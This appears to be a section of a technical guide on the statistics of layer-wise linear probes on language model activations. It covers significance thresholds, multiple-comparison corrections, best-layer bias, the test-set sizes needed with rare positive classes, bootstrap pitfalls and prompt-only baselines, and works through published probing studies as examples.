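With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value multiplied by 33 is 0.16, so no layer can pass, even with a perfect score. With 659 shuffles, a layer passes only if it beats all of them. In the running example, 659 shuffles of the nested procedure would take about 2.8 million fits, compared with 858,000 for 200 shuffles.

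The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false findings among the layers reported. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/33, and reports the first k layers. With 200 shuffles, four layers at the smallest possible p-value are enough to be reported, but three or fewer are not enough on their own.

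A researcher who reports 20 layers on this basis should expect about one of them to be a false positive. That error rate may be acceptable for a claim that the label is readable through much of the network, but it is too high for a claim about one particular layer. The 5% is also an average over many experiments. Because accuracy at neighbouring layers rises and falls together, false positives can occur in blocks, so one experiment may have several while another has none.

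| Method | Quantity limited to 5% | Fewest shuffles for 33 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise limit | Chance of a false crossing at one given layer | 19 |
| Bonferroni | Chance of any false crossing in the sweep | 659 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Average share of false layers among those reported | 19 if all 33 layers reach the smallest p-value, 659 if only one does |
| Maximum over layers | Chance of any false crossing in the sweep | 19 |

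Nineteen shuffles make a p-value of 0.05 possible, but a few hundred give a much steadier threshold. For a layer sweep, the maximum-over-layers threshold is usually the best choice because it accounts for the correlation between layers and needs no more refits than the pointwise band.

### The same arithmetic for Llama-3.3-70B

Jalal-Kamali probed 20 layers with 200 label shuffles per layer. The paper applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to its 330 comparisons of model behaviour but leaves the probe p-values uncorrected. At the 0.05 level, a Bonferroni correction over 20 layers requires a p-value of at most 0.0025, which takes at least 399 shuffles. With 200, the smallest possible corrected p-value is about 0.10, so even the peak balanced accuracy of 0.866 would not be significant.

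This failure comes from the number of shuffles. The evidence for a signal is still strong, because sixteen layers, from 16 to 76, beat all 200 of their shuffles. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, layers with the smallest possible p-value pass if there are at least two of them, so all 16 pass.

The maximum-over-layers threshold can also be roughly estimated from the published figures. The score of 0.63 at layer 0 was not significantly above the scores from shuffled labels. If those shuffled scores are bell-shaped and centred on 0.5, their standard deviation must be about 0.08 or more. Using 0.08 for all 20 layers and treating them as independent gives a threshold of about 0.72. The plateau of 0.83 to 0.87 from layer 36 onward is well above that, while the 0.74 at layer 20 is only just above it. The earliest significant layers, from 4 to 12, may not exceed it.

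### Why the best layer's score is too high

A score can pass the corrected threshold and still overstate how readable the label is. Every observed score is the layer's true score plus an error, and choosing the highest score favours layers with positive errors. If 33 layers were equally readable and had independent errors, the best observed score would average about 2.1 standard deviations above their shared true score.

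Choosing the best layer inflates the reported score only through the part of the error that differs between layers. If the held-out prompts happen to be easy, all layers score too high, and choosing among them adds no further error. If the part that differs has a standard deviation of 0.015 in AUROC, the best of 33 layers would score about 0.03 too high on average.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on textbook-style exam questions to tell right medical answers from wrong ones. They probed every second layer of four models and tested the probes on 100 other questions, each written in four styles. For each model and style, they reported the AUROC of the layer that scored highest on those same test questions.

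Mishra and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels and report an average AUROC of 0.488 over all layers, which is close to chance. A best-layer score, however, should be compared with the best layer of the shuffled probes. When they took that layer, the AUROCs ranged from 0.497 to 0.622 across the 16 combinations of model and style and averaged about 0.56. The chance level for a best-layer score is therefore about 0.07 higher than the average over all layers.

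For textbook-style questions this makes little difference. The best-layer AUROCs are 0.73 to 0.80 with real labels and 0.51 to 0.56 with shuffled ones. The gap is much smaller for questions rewritten as clinical notes, where the scores are 0.61 to 0.68 with real labels on held-out questions and 0.55 to 0.61 with shuffled ones. The paper gives a single shuffled value for each model and style. Without the spread of such values, a reader can't tell how easily chance could produce the smaller gap.

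Choosing layers on test data also made a main result smaller. With the best layer chosen for each style, AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 from textbook style to the other three styles. When Mishra and colleagues chose one layer per model using only textbook questions, it fell by 0.160. Some of this difference may be real, since the best layer could differ between styles. But a monitor that must use one layer for text of unknown style would get the lower scores.

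For questions from other exams, the main results use the layer chosen on the original data. Choosing a new layer for each test set would have raised the average AUROC from about 0.65 to 0.67 on a set of 500 questions, and from 0.56 to 0.59 on a set of 100. The gain was larger on the smaller set, as would be expected from luck, but two test sets are too few to establish that luck was the cause.

Kazei measured the bias directly. His main measure is the margin by which accuracy at the best of 29 depths exceeds that of the best classifier given only the question. To see how large this margin can be by chance, he repeatedly shuffled the labels and took the peak over all layers each time. The margins averaged +0.6 points, and their 95th percentile was +1.3 points.

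When Kazei predicted whether Llama 3.2 3B would answer correctly, the peak margin was +0.94 points, and it ranged from +0.21 to +1.88 across 30 balanced subsamples of the data. That range excludes zero, but the chance level for a peak margin is above zero, so Kazei does not count margins of about one point as evidence. He adds that the check used a simpler baseline than the main results, so 1.3 points is a guide to the size of the bias, not an exact cutoff.

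The bias was 0.6 points on his data and about seven points in the medical study, so no standard correction can be subtracted from a peak. The two studies differ in the score, the number of test examples and the probe. Researchers have to run the shuffles on their own data.

### Choosing the layer without the test data

Choosing the layer inside the training data or fixing it beforehand removes the bias. In nested cross-validation, the layer can be tuned as another setting, like the penalty C. For each outer fold, the researcher compares all 165 combinations of 33 depths and five values of C on the inner folds, refits the best combination on the 400 training prompts, and scores it on the 100 held-out prompts. This takes 4,130 fits, slightly fewer than the full sweep, because each outer fold needs only one final probe.

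The selected layer may differ across the five outer folds. The average score then estimates how well the whole procedure, including layer selection, works on new prompts, not how well any one layer does. If the folds yield layers 9, 14, 15, 22 and 27, the researcher cannot name a best layer but can still use the average score. To compare that score with chance, the researcher repeats the layer selection for every shuffle of the labels. Each shuffle gives one score, so the ordinary p-value needs no further correction for the number of layers.

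Choosing one layer in advance is simpler and loses little accuracy if many layers have similar scores. The choice can be based on a different dataset or an earlier study of the same model. Averaging the scores over a block of layers chosen in advance, such as the middle third, also avoids selecting the layer with the highest score.

A layer can be worth choosing for reasons other than its score. Jalal-Kamali changed the model's activations at layer 40 because it is in the middle of the accuracy plateau and the change can still affect half the network. That choice still relied on the curve, but a layer in the middle of a plateau is less likely to have been selected because of a chance high score than the single highest-scoring layer.

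### Peaks and rises need paired comparisons

Shuffled labels can show that a layer's score is better than chance, but not that one layer is better than another, because every shuffle removes the signal from both. A claim about the shape of a curve needs an estimate of the difference between layers, with its own uncertainty.

All layers see the same prompts, so the comparison should be paired. If the scores A and B at two layers have variances Var(A) and Var(B), the variance of their difference is

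Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If two layers' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.04 and their correlation is 0.9, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.018. If the scores were independent, it would be 0.057. Error bars drawn separately at each layer don't show the covariance, so two layers with overlapping bars may still differ reliably.

The bootstrap is a practical way to compare the two layers. The researcher draws 500 prompts with replacement from the original 500, keeps each prompt's saved scores from both layers together, and recomputes the difference in AUROC. Repeating this a few thousand times gives an interval for the difference. To keep the fold structure, the researcher should draw separately within each fold and class. The interval accounts for chance variation in which prompts were scored, but not for variation from refitting the probes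 on other training prompts, so it is somewhat too narrow.

For accuracy, McNemar's exact test uses only the prompts on which the two layers disagree. Suppose one layer labels 89 of 100 prompts correctly and another labels 86. If only the first layer is right on five prompts and only the second is right on two, the p-value is the probability that seven fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly. That probability is 45%, so the three-point difference is no evidence of a peak.

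Testing the highest-scoring layer against its neighbours brings back the selection problem, because that layer was chosen for its score. One solution is to pick the candidate peak on half of the prompts and test it on the other half. Another is to bootstrap the whole curve and record which layer scores highest in each draw. If layer 18 scores highest in 30% of the draws and covering 95% of them takes layers 12 to 25, the results support only a peak somewhere in that range.

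The one-standard-deviation ranges that Kazei lists are a simpler alternative. He takes the standard deviation over the five folds, and four of his results for Qwen3-1.7B show how much the ranges vary:

| Label | Questions | Best layer | Accuracy and standard deviation | Layers within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question concerns events after the training data ends | 784 | 13 | 0.982 ± 0.005 | 10–20 |
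| Refusal or wrong answer | 549 | 28 | 0.894 ± 0.019 | 16–28 |
| Answer is correct | 784 | 18 | 0.824 ± 0.031 | 10–28 |
| Answer is correct, obscure questions only | 153 | 7 | 0.805 ± 0.063 | 1–28 |

For refusals, the data support a claim about the second half of the 28 layers, but not about layer 28 in particular. These ranges are not confidence intervals. The spread over folds includes differences in fold difficulty that affect all layers alike, which makes the ranges wider than a paired comparison would. But luck has probably raised the best score, which makes them narrower.

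In the medical study, a median of eight layers had confidence intervals that overlapped with the best layer's. Many layers could therefore be the best one, and the score hardly depends on which layer is chosen. This describes the result more accurately than Mishra and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of layer is stable.

A rise is easier to test than a peak because it can be tested with a single comparison. Before seeing the curve, the researcher can decide to subtract the average score over the first third of the layers from the average over the last third, and then bootstrap that difference. This gives one interval instead of 32 comparisons between neighbours, and averaging over many layers reduces the noise.

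### The first significant layer is not an onset

The position of the first layer whose score passes the threshold depends on the size of the dataset as well as on the model, so it is not necessarily the layer where the label first appears.

Suppose the true AUROC in the running example rises by 0.01 per layer, from 0.50 at the embedding to 0.82 at layer 32, and ignore the noise in the real curve. With a standard deviation of 0.04 and a threshold of 0.62, the first layer to pass is about layer 12. Four times as many prompts would halve the standard deviation and lower the threshold to about 0.56, which layer 6 would be the first to pass. The supposed onset moves by six layers although the model is the same. This example has no onset, because the rise is equally steep everywhere.

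A non-significant score at one layer and a significant score at the next also do not show that the two layers differ. In the sweep by Jalal-Kamali, the score is significant at layer 4 but not at layer 0, where balanced accuracy is already 0.63. Perhaps the label is partly readable at layer 0 and there were too few prompts to confirm it. Only a paired comparison could show that the two layers differ.

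A better definition of onset uses the size of the score instead of its significance. For example, onset can be the first layer where AUROC reaches the midpoint between its value at the embedding and its average over the last few layers. More prompts then make the estimate more precise without moving it systematically toward earlier layers. Bootstrapping the whole curve gives an interval for the onset, such as layers 9 to 19. If that interval covers most of the network, either the curve rises too gradually or the data are too noisy to place the onset at any particular depth.

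## How many examples of each class are needed

The running example has 500 prompts, but the uncertainty in its curve comes almost entirely from the 60 positive ones. The held-out part has only 12 positive prompts, so adding thousands of negatives would barely make the scores more precise.

### The rarer class limits precision

Suppose a probe's true recall on positives is R₊ and the researcher scores it on n₊ independent positives. The observed recall then has a standard error of √[R₊(1 − R₊)/n₊]. The total number of prompts does not appear in this formula. Balanced accuracy averages two recalls, so its variance is

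¼ × [R₊(1 − R₊)/n₊ + R₋(1 − R₋)/n₋]

For the example probe, with recalls of 0.50 and 0.91, the 12 positives contribute 96% of this variance. The standard error is 0.074, so the 95% interval for the balanced accuracy of 0.70 is about 0.56 to 0.85. Adding 12 more positives would lower the standard error to 0.053, while having ten times as many negatives would lower it only to 0.072.

The table shows how precisely a test set measures recall. The second column gives the half-width of a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors) when recall is near 0.5. The last two columns give the lower end of the interval when the probe finds every positive.

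| Positives in the test set | Half-width near 0.5 | All found: Wilson lower limit | All found: Clopper–Pearson lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Halving the width takes four times as many positives.

The last two columns use different formulas because the ordinary standard error fails at the extremes. If the probe finds all 12 positives, R₊(1 − R₊) is zero, so the interval has no width even though the probe could still miss other positives. The Wilson interval contains every true recall within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error computed at the true recall. Its lower limit is n₊/(n₊ + 3.84) when the probe finds all n₊ positives. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and excludes a true recall only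 if a result at least as extreme as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5% or less. Its lower limit in the same case is 0.025^(1/n₊). Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually a little wider because they guarantee at least 95% coverage, while Wilson intervals come close to 95% on average. For the example probe, which found 6 of 12 positives, Wilson gives 0.25 to 0.75 and Clopper–Pearson gives 0.21 to 0.79.

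Recent work on language models uses both intervals. Jalal-Kamali reports Wilson intervals for the rates of different behaviours, and a behaviour that never occurs in 100 prompts has an interval of 0 to 0.04. Kazei uses a Clopper–Pearson interval for an intervention that changed the opening word of all 30 answers tested, and notes that the true rate could be as low as 0.88.

The Qwen probe of Bonás and colleagues detected both unsafe responses in its validation data. Even if those two responses were independent, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probe's recall would run from 0.16 to 1. The responses came from one family of scenarios, so the real uncertainty is greater.

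### What an AUROC has to exceed

If a probe's scores contain no information about the label, every ordering of the test prompts is equally likely. AUROC then averages 0.5, with a standard error of

√[(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 · n₊ · n₋)]

With 12 positives and 88 negatives, the standard deviation of AUROC under chance is 0.089. An AUROC must exceed about 0.65 to be significant at the one-sided 5% level for a single layer chosen in advance. With a Bonferroni correction over 33 layers, the threshold rises to about 0.76. The example probe's 0.82 exceeds both thresholds, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.97, by the usual approximation for scores away from chance.

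For all but tiny samples, the formula is close to √[(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)/12]. As the number of negatives grows, 1/n₋ approaches zero but 1/n₊ doesn't change. With 12 positives, the standard error therefore can't fall below 0.083, however many negatives there are.

A limit that keeps false alarms rare can still miss a real signal. Statistical power is the probability that a real effect of a given size exceeds the limit. If a layer's true AUROC is 0.75, the test on the running example's held-out data has about 89% power with the single-layer limit, but only about 43% with the Bonferroni limit. A researcher who applies the correction would therefore miss this useful probe more often than not.

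To plan a test set, the researcher can turn the calculation around. Let A be the smallest AUROC worth detecting and π the share of positives. For 80% power, the number of positives in the test set has to be about

n₊ = (z + 0.84)² / [12 · (1 − π) · (A − 0.5)²]

where z is 1.64 for one layer and 2.96 for a Bonferroni correction over 33. This treats the standard error as the same at A as at 0.5, which is nearly true up to about 0.75 and somewhat cautious above that. With 12% positives, it gives these counts:

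| True AUROC | Positives needed, one layer | Positives needed, 33 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 235 | 550 |
| 0.60 | 59 | 137 |
| 0.65 | 26 | 61 |
| 0.70 | 15 | 34 |
| 0.80 | 7 | 15 |

The required number of examples grows with the inverse square of the distance from 0.5, so it depends far more on the size of the effect than on the number of layers. The maximum-over-layers threshold usually requires fewer positives than the last column lists, because neighbouring layers are correlated. The smallest counts in the table are rough, because a bell curve is a poor approximation with seven positives.

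With very few examples, the number of possible labellings also limits an exact test. Ten test prompts with two positives can be labelled in only 45 ways, but a Bonferroni correction over 33 layers requires at least 660. Reaching 660 takes 37 prompts with two positives or 17 with three. Even then, the result is significant only if the probe ranks every positive above every negative.

### How many flags it takes to beat the majority-class rate

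A probe is more accurate than always predicting the majority class only if its true positives outnumber its false positives. The two methods differ only on the prompts that the probe flags as minority class, so McNemar's exact test uses only those prompts. If the probe were no more accurate than the constant answer, each flag would have at most a 50% chance of being correct. The one-sided p-value is the probability of getting at least the observed number of true positives if that chance were exactly 50%.

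With no false alarms, five true positives give p = 1/32, or 0.031, while four give 0.063. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore requires at least five. A two-sided test requires six, and a Bonferroni correction over 33 layers raises the one-sided minimum to ten. The held-out part of the running example has 12 positives, so a probe could pass the corrected test there only by finding at least ten of them with no false alarms.

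At its high threshold, the example probe had an accuracy of 0.90, two points above the majority-class rate, with four true positives and two false alarms. Its answers differed from always answering "negative" only on those six examples, and six coin tosses give four or more heads 34% of the time. The two-point margin is therefore little evidence that the probe is more accurate than that baseline.

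Real probes raise false alarms, so the number of flags needed depends on the probe's precision. If 70% of a probe's flags are correct in the long run, 37 flags give 80% power. The test is significant when at least 24 of the 37 are true positives, and such a probe would average about 26 true positives. At 80% precision, about 18 flags are enough, while at 60%, more than 150 are needed.

To produce 37 flags, a probe with a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 0.5 needs a test set with about 52 positives, or more than 430 prompts if 12% are positive. On the 100 held-out prompts, the same probe would make about nine flags, and the comparison with the majority-class rate would have only about 20% power. That comparison needs far more data than a test for any signal at all. A test based on AUROC can detect signal with 15 positives if the true AUROC is 0.70.

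Jalal-Kamali did this kind of calculation for comparisons between whole models, testing whether 20, 50 or 100 prompts were enough to detect a behaviour that one model shows 30% of the time and another never shows, at a significance level of 0.001. The power was 1.7% with 20 prompts, 92% with 50 and above 99.99% with 100. It rises so steeply because the two-sided test can reach that significance level only if the models differ on at least 11 prompts. On average, they would differ on 6 prompts out of 20 and 15 out of 50.

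A rare behaviour may also fail to appear in the sample. Jalal-Kamali notes that a behaviour with a true rate of 2% has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 prompts. But one occurrence is not enough to fit and test a probe, and at that rate a test set with 50 positives would need about 2,500 prompts.

### Training data is a separate requirement

The number of training examples determines how good a probe is, and the number of test examples determines how well a researcher can measure it. A probe trained on too little data has a lower true score, so it is more likely to miss a signal that is there, but it does not produce false findings as long as the test data is separate. Tyagi and Heimersheim claim that probes are reliable with a handful of positive training examples, but checking such a probe still takes a test set of the sizes above.

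The number of positives also limits how well a probe can be trained. In a rough model, the activations vary equally in 100 directions with standard deviation 1, the class averages are a distance of 2 apart, and the probe uses the difference of class means. The error in the estimated direction grows with 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative training examples. A perfect direction would give an AUROC of 0.92. The running example's 48 positives and 352 negatives would give about 0.87, and ten positives with the same negatives would give about 0.77. Doubling the positives from 48 would raise the AUROC to 0.89, while doubling the negatives instead would leave it at 0.87. Real activations don't vary equally in all directions, so the numbers will differ.

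An early attempt at a general rule came from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*. They asked how much data a researcher needs to tell two probing set-ups apart, such as the same probe on two language models. The researcher first runs a small pilot study and takes half the difference between the two scores. A generalization bound, a theorem about how far a fitted classifier can fall short of the best one of its kind, then gives the training size that keeps the error below that value:

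N = 2 · log(2|F|/δ) / (half the difference)²

|F| is the number of different probes that the software can represent, and δ is the permitted chance of failure, which they set to 10⁻⁸. With training, validation and test sets in the ratio 4:1:1, the total is 1.5 times N. Zhu and colleagues then checked the power by drawing many samples from the test data and counting how often McNemar's test was significant.

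| Comparison | Recommended training examples | Training examples that gave 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and a deliberately damaged copy | 17,331 to 49,647 | 1,024 |
| BERT and GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors | 158,315 to 4,600,037 | 16,384 |
| Linear and nonlinear probes on BERT | 801,472 to 7,757,460 | More than 65,000, if any |

The ranges cover pilot studies of different sizes. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the recommended sizes always provide enough power, which is true for the first two comparisons. But the recommendations were also about 10 to 280 times larger than necessary, so they would be poor guides for setting a budget. They are unstable because N depends on the square of a difference that the pilot study measures poorly. The recommendation of 4.6 million came from a pilot in which the two models happened to differ by less than one point.

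A more basic problem with the formula is that Zhu and colleagues miscount the possible probes. For D inputs and 32 bits per weight, they use 2³² × (D + 1), but the weights can take any combination of values, so the number should be (2³²)^(D+1). With BERT's 768 inputs, the correct count would raise the first recommendation from about 22,000 examples to about 8 million. The comparison needed about a thousand, so the bound is too loose for choosing a sample size.

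The power simulation is the more useful half of the method. In one test, Zhu and colleagues compared GloVe vectors with copies that had added random noise. With a noise variance of 0.1, 1,024 test examples were enough to tell them apart. With a variance of 0.03, it took up to 16,384. All their datasets had equal numbers of each class, so the results give no direct evidence about rare labels.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoders help when training sets are small or imbalanced, using 113 two-class datasets. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and, in a separate experiment, the share of positives from 5% to 95%. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, many of which people can interpret. If one of those features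 matches the label, a probe might need fewer examples.

For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best method, first from five standard methods including logistic regression and then from those five plus sparse-autoencoder probes. In some conditions they chose the added probes for up to 40 datasets, but adding them did not raise average test AUROC at any training size or class ratio. A researcher with few positives therefore has little reason to expect richer features to make up for the shortage.

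Test sets had at least 100 examples and averaged 1,945, and in the imbalance experiment they had the same class ratio as the training data. A test set of 100 examples with 5% positives has only five positives, and chance alone gives AUROC a standard error of 0.13. A curve for one such dataset would be nearly useless, but the average over 113 datasets can be quite precise.

No general rule gives the number of training examples a new label needs, so the researcher checks with a learning curve, refitting the probe with 12, 24 and 48 positive training examples and scoring each version on the same test prompts. If the score is still rising at 48, more training data would probably help, and a low score at that layer is only weak evidence that the label can't be read there.

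### Folds do not multiply the sample

With a single split, positives held out for testing can't be used for training. In the running example, holding out 12 of the 60 positives makes the test imprecise, while holding out 30 leaves only 30 for training. Five-fold cross-validation largely avoids this tradeoff because it scores all 60 positives while each probe still trains on 48. Compared with holding out 12, it reduces the half-width for a recall near 0.5 from 0.28 to about 0.13, and the null standard error of AUROC from 0.089 to about 0.04.

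In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) trained a separate probe for each combination of three models, three benchmarks and three ways of prompting, using 200 questions each time to predict whether the model would answer correctly. A single 60/20/20 split left 40 questions for testing. When the models answered directly, about a third of their answers were correct, so a typical test set would hold about 14 correct answers and 26 wrong ones. The null standard error of the AUROC would then be 0.097, so an AUROC of 0.65 would not be significant. Scoring all 200 questions by cross-validation would have reduced the standard error to about 0.043.

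Vera found AUROC above chance in only some of the 27 combinations. With so few test questions, the test may have missed real signals in the others. Vera warns that the sample is too small to draw conclusions about small differences, and reports that several probes scored much higher on training data than on test data.

Cross-validation uses each of the researcher's 60 positives in training four times if there are five folds, but it doesn't add new positives. Repeating the procedure with ten new fold assignments would give 600 predictions for the same 60 prompts. This is worth doing because it averages out the variation from how prompts are assigned to folds, but if the 60 prompts happen to be unusually easy, all ten estimates will be too high.

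The standard deviation over folds is also a poor basis for a standard error. The fold scores are correlated, because any two of the five training sets share 300 of their 400 prompts. Let σ be the standard deviation of one fold's score and ρ the correlation between two folds. The average of five folds then has variance

σ² · (1 + 4ρ) / 5

while the spread among the five scores reflects only σ²(1 − ρ). With σ = 0.089 and ρ = 0.2, the true standard error is 0.054, but dividing the observed spread by √5 gives 0.036 on average. The researcher can't correct this from the five scores alone, because an error common to all folds leaves no trace in the differences between them. Refitting on shuffled labels measures the spread directly under the null hypothesis.

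### Two ways a bootstrap fails with few positives

Kazei's results for Llama 3.2 3B include a case where an interval excluded zero and a better one did not. The quantity of interest was again the probe's peak margin, in percentage points, over the best classifier given only the question, computed on 30 balanced subsamples for each set of questions. For two sets, wrong answers were rare, which left few examples per class:

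| Questions | Examples per class | Average margin | Range over 30 subsamples | 95% interval from resampling questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events before the training data ends | 57 | +11.4 | +5.2 to +19.5 | −2.0 to +8.5 |
| The obscure ones among these | 38 | +12.3 | +2.7 to +23.7 | −3.3 to +11.8 |

The subsamples gave positive margins all 30 times. When Kazei resampled individual questions 400 times, both intervals included zero.

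The subsample range was too narrow because every subsample contained all 57, or all 38, of the wrong answers. Only the correct answers, which were plentiful, varied between subsamples. The range therefore left out the uncertainty from the rarer class, which is the larger part. Resampling questions with replacement includes it, because each draw omits some wrong answers and repeats others.

The two columns are not fully comparable. For the resampling check, Kazei fixed the layer instead of choosing the best of 29, which may explain part of the drop. He also used a simpler baseline, based on the words in the question. He treats the two margins as point estimates and does not claim that they differ from zero.

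In Kazei's direct probes for refusals, subsample ranges were much wider when there were few examples. Qwen3-1.7B refused only 39 questions in one benchmark and 28 in another, and its ranges were 0 to +20 points and −3 to +32. Llama refused far more often, and with 297 and 252 examples per class, its ranges were +16 to +22 and +23 to +30. Kazei dropped the sports questions for Qwen because it answered none of the 26 correctly, so a probe for correct answers would have had no positive examples.

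Bonás and colleagues ran into a different problem when they resampled the 11 families of scenarios in their validation data 10,000 times to put an interval on their probe's balanced accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, 3,491 of the resamples contained only safe responses, so balanced accuracy was undefined for them. This is about what we would expect, because both unsafe responses came from one family, and the chance that 11 draws with replacement all miss that family is (10/11)¹¹, or 35%.

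The remaining resamples are also misleading. Each one includes the only family with unsafe responses, and the probe caught both of those responses, so its recall is always 1. The interval can be narrow even though all the evidence about recall comes from one family. Bonás and colleagues point this out and report the discarded resamples separately.

One-class resamples become rare as the number of positives grows. With k independent positives in a large dataset, about e^(−k) of the resamples contain none, which is 14% for two and 0.7% for five. Resampling each class separately prevents them. But neither adding positives nor resampling by class gives a useful bootstrap interval when the probe finds every positive. If it finds all 12, every resample also has a recall of 1, so the interval has zero width, and the Clopper–Pearson lower limit of 0.74 is a better guide.

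### Why a fixed minimum is not enough

The number of positives needed depends on the claim, so a fixed rule such as "at least 30 positives" does not suit every case. Thirty test positives are more than enough to detect an AUROC of 0.80 over 33 layers, but far too few to detect one of 0.60. With 30 positives, a recall near 0.5 has a margin of error of 0.18. For training, the old rule of ten positives per fitted weight would require 40,960 positives for a probe with 4,096 weights, although a strong penalty on the weights makes probes usable with a small fraction of that.

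Such rules also don't specify whether to count positives in the whole dataset or in each test fold, or whether to count paraphrases separately. With five-fold cross-validation, thirty positives in the dataset give six per test fold. Thirty paraphrases of three requests are closer to three independent positives than to thirty.

A minimum can still be useful for ruling out test sets that are too small. With fewer than five minority-class examples in the test set, even a perfect probe cannot beat the majority-class rate at the one-sided 5% level. Above that minimum, researchers should choose the sample size based on the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest result that would change their conclusion, such as the lowest AUROC at which a monitor would be worth building. They should not base it on the difference seen in a small pilot study, which may be mostly noise.

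The procedure is:

1. State the claim and the smallest effect of interest. For the running example, suppose this is an AUROC of 0.70 at any of the 33 depths.
2. Find the number of test positives that gives 80% power. The AUROC table gives 34 with a Bonferroni correction.
3. If the application needs an estimate of recall with half-width h, compute 0.96/h² as well. A half-width of 0.10 takes 96 positives. If it needs accuracy above the majority-class rate, work from the expected number of flags. Use the largest of the results.
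4. With cross-validation, allow for correlation between folds. At ρ = 0.2, the variance is 1.8 times as large, so 34 positives become about 61. Shuffled-label refits on pilot data can replace this guess.
5. Count groups of related prompts, not individual prompts, if the groups share a label.
6. Divide by the share of positives and add a margin, because the number of positives in a sample varies. At 12%, 61 positives take 508 prompts on average, but about 600 for a 90% chance of getting that many. At 2%, the average is already 3,050.
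7. Check the training size with a learning curve.
8. Test the plan by simulation. Add an artificial signal of the chosen size to pilot activations, run the full sweep many times on samples of the planned size, and count how often it detects the signal.

Deliberately collecting extra positives takes less work than collecting more prompts at random. Recall and AUROC don't depend on the class ratio, so a test set that is half positive measures them well. Accuracy and precision must be recalculated for the real share of positives, and the extra positives must resemble those that occur in use.

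By this estimate, the 60 positives in the running example are about enough to detect an AUROC of 0.70, while detecting 0.60 would take nearly 250. Differences between layers are harder to detect. With the earlier figures, a standard deviation of 0.04 at each layer and a correlation of 0.9, the smallest difference in AUROC that 60 positives can detect with 80% power is about 0.05. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 380. A researcher who cannot collect enough positives can limit the claim to one layer chosen in advance, where detecting an AUROC of 0.70 takes only about 27, even after allowing for correlated folds.

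## What a curve above both baselines still does not show

Suppose that at many layers in the running example, the AUROC is above the maximum-over-layers threshold and the accuracy is above the majority-class rate. The researcher can then say that the activations are related to the labels and predict them for new prompts of the same kind. Neither baseline tests whether the model computes in advance that it is about to make a faulty tool call, or whether this internal signal helps to produce the fault.

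*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists four ways that interpretability studies fail. One is to measure whether a linear probe can decode a concept and then report that the network computes it. Getting from that measurement to that claim requires several premises, and each needs its own comparison.

| Premise | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Simple facts about the prompt do not predict the label equally well | Prompt-feature baseline |
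| The signal is specific to this model | The same probe on another model's activations |
| Training produced the signal | The same probe on networks with random weights |
| The probe is not just looking up memorised words | Control task |
| The signal is not peculiar to one dataset | Transfer to new data without refitting |
| The model's output depends on the signal | Changing the activations |

### How a date in the prompt beats the null band

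Shuffling breaks every link between a label and its prompt, including links to wording, length, topic and dates. If one of these features predicts the label, a probe fitted to the real labels can use it to outperform probes fitted to shuffled labels.

Suppose 60 of the 500 prompts in the running example mention a date, and the model handles dates so badly that 42 of those 60 are positive. The other 440 prompts contain the remaining 18 positives. Flagging every prompt with a date finds 70% of the positives and raises 18 false alarms. Its accuracy is 0.928, which is 4.8 points above the majority-class rate, and its AUROC is 0.83, far above the shuffled-label threshold of about 0.62.

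A model needs to represent dates to answer questions about them, so its activations will probably contain the date whether or not the model represents its own errors. A probe that had learned only to classify questions by date would beat both baselines. Its accuracy at the last token would also rise from 0.5 at the embedding layer as attention copied the date to that token.

### What the prompt alone can predict

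Kazei fits four prompt-feature baselines, all logistic regressions that see the question or facts about it but no activations:

- one uses the words and word pairs in the question, with more weight on rarer ones (a method called TF-IDF);
- one uses simple measurements, such as the question's length, its number of capitalised words and any year it mentions;
- one adds the subject, which is science, history, culture or cinema;
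- one also adds a category that a person assigned: well known, obscure, or about events after the model's training data ends.

The last baseline is deliberately hard to beat, because the category it uses is close to a rating of difficulty. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of those about later events. The table compares Kazei's strongest baseline for each label with the probe at its best layer. He leaves the category out when the label is whether a question concerns later events, because that label is part of the category.

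| Label for Qwen3-1.7B | Strongest prompt baseline | Probe | Margin over majority-class rate | Margin over prompt baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 0.800 | 0.824 | 12.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Answer is correct, earlier events only | 0.818 | 0.848 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Answer is correct, obscure questions only | 0.830 | 0.805 | 13.8 | −2.5 |
| Question concerns later events | 0.952 | 0.982 | 36.0 | 3.0 |
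| Refusal or wrong answer | 0.820 | 0.894 | 16.2 | 7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, later events only | 0.774 | 0.870 | 24.4 | 9.6 |

The probe for correct answers beats the majority-class rate by 12.4 points, but 10 of those points can be gained without looking inside the model. On the obscure questions, surface features such as length and capital letters predict success better than the probe does at the best of 29 depths. Less of the refusal probe's margin can be matched this way. It classifies about 41 more of the 549 questions correctly than the word-based baseline, and its lead over that baseline is even larger among questions about later events, where the date alone can't separate the classes.

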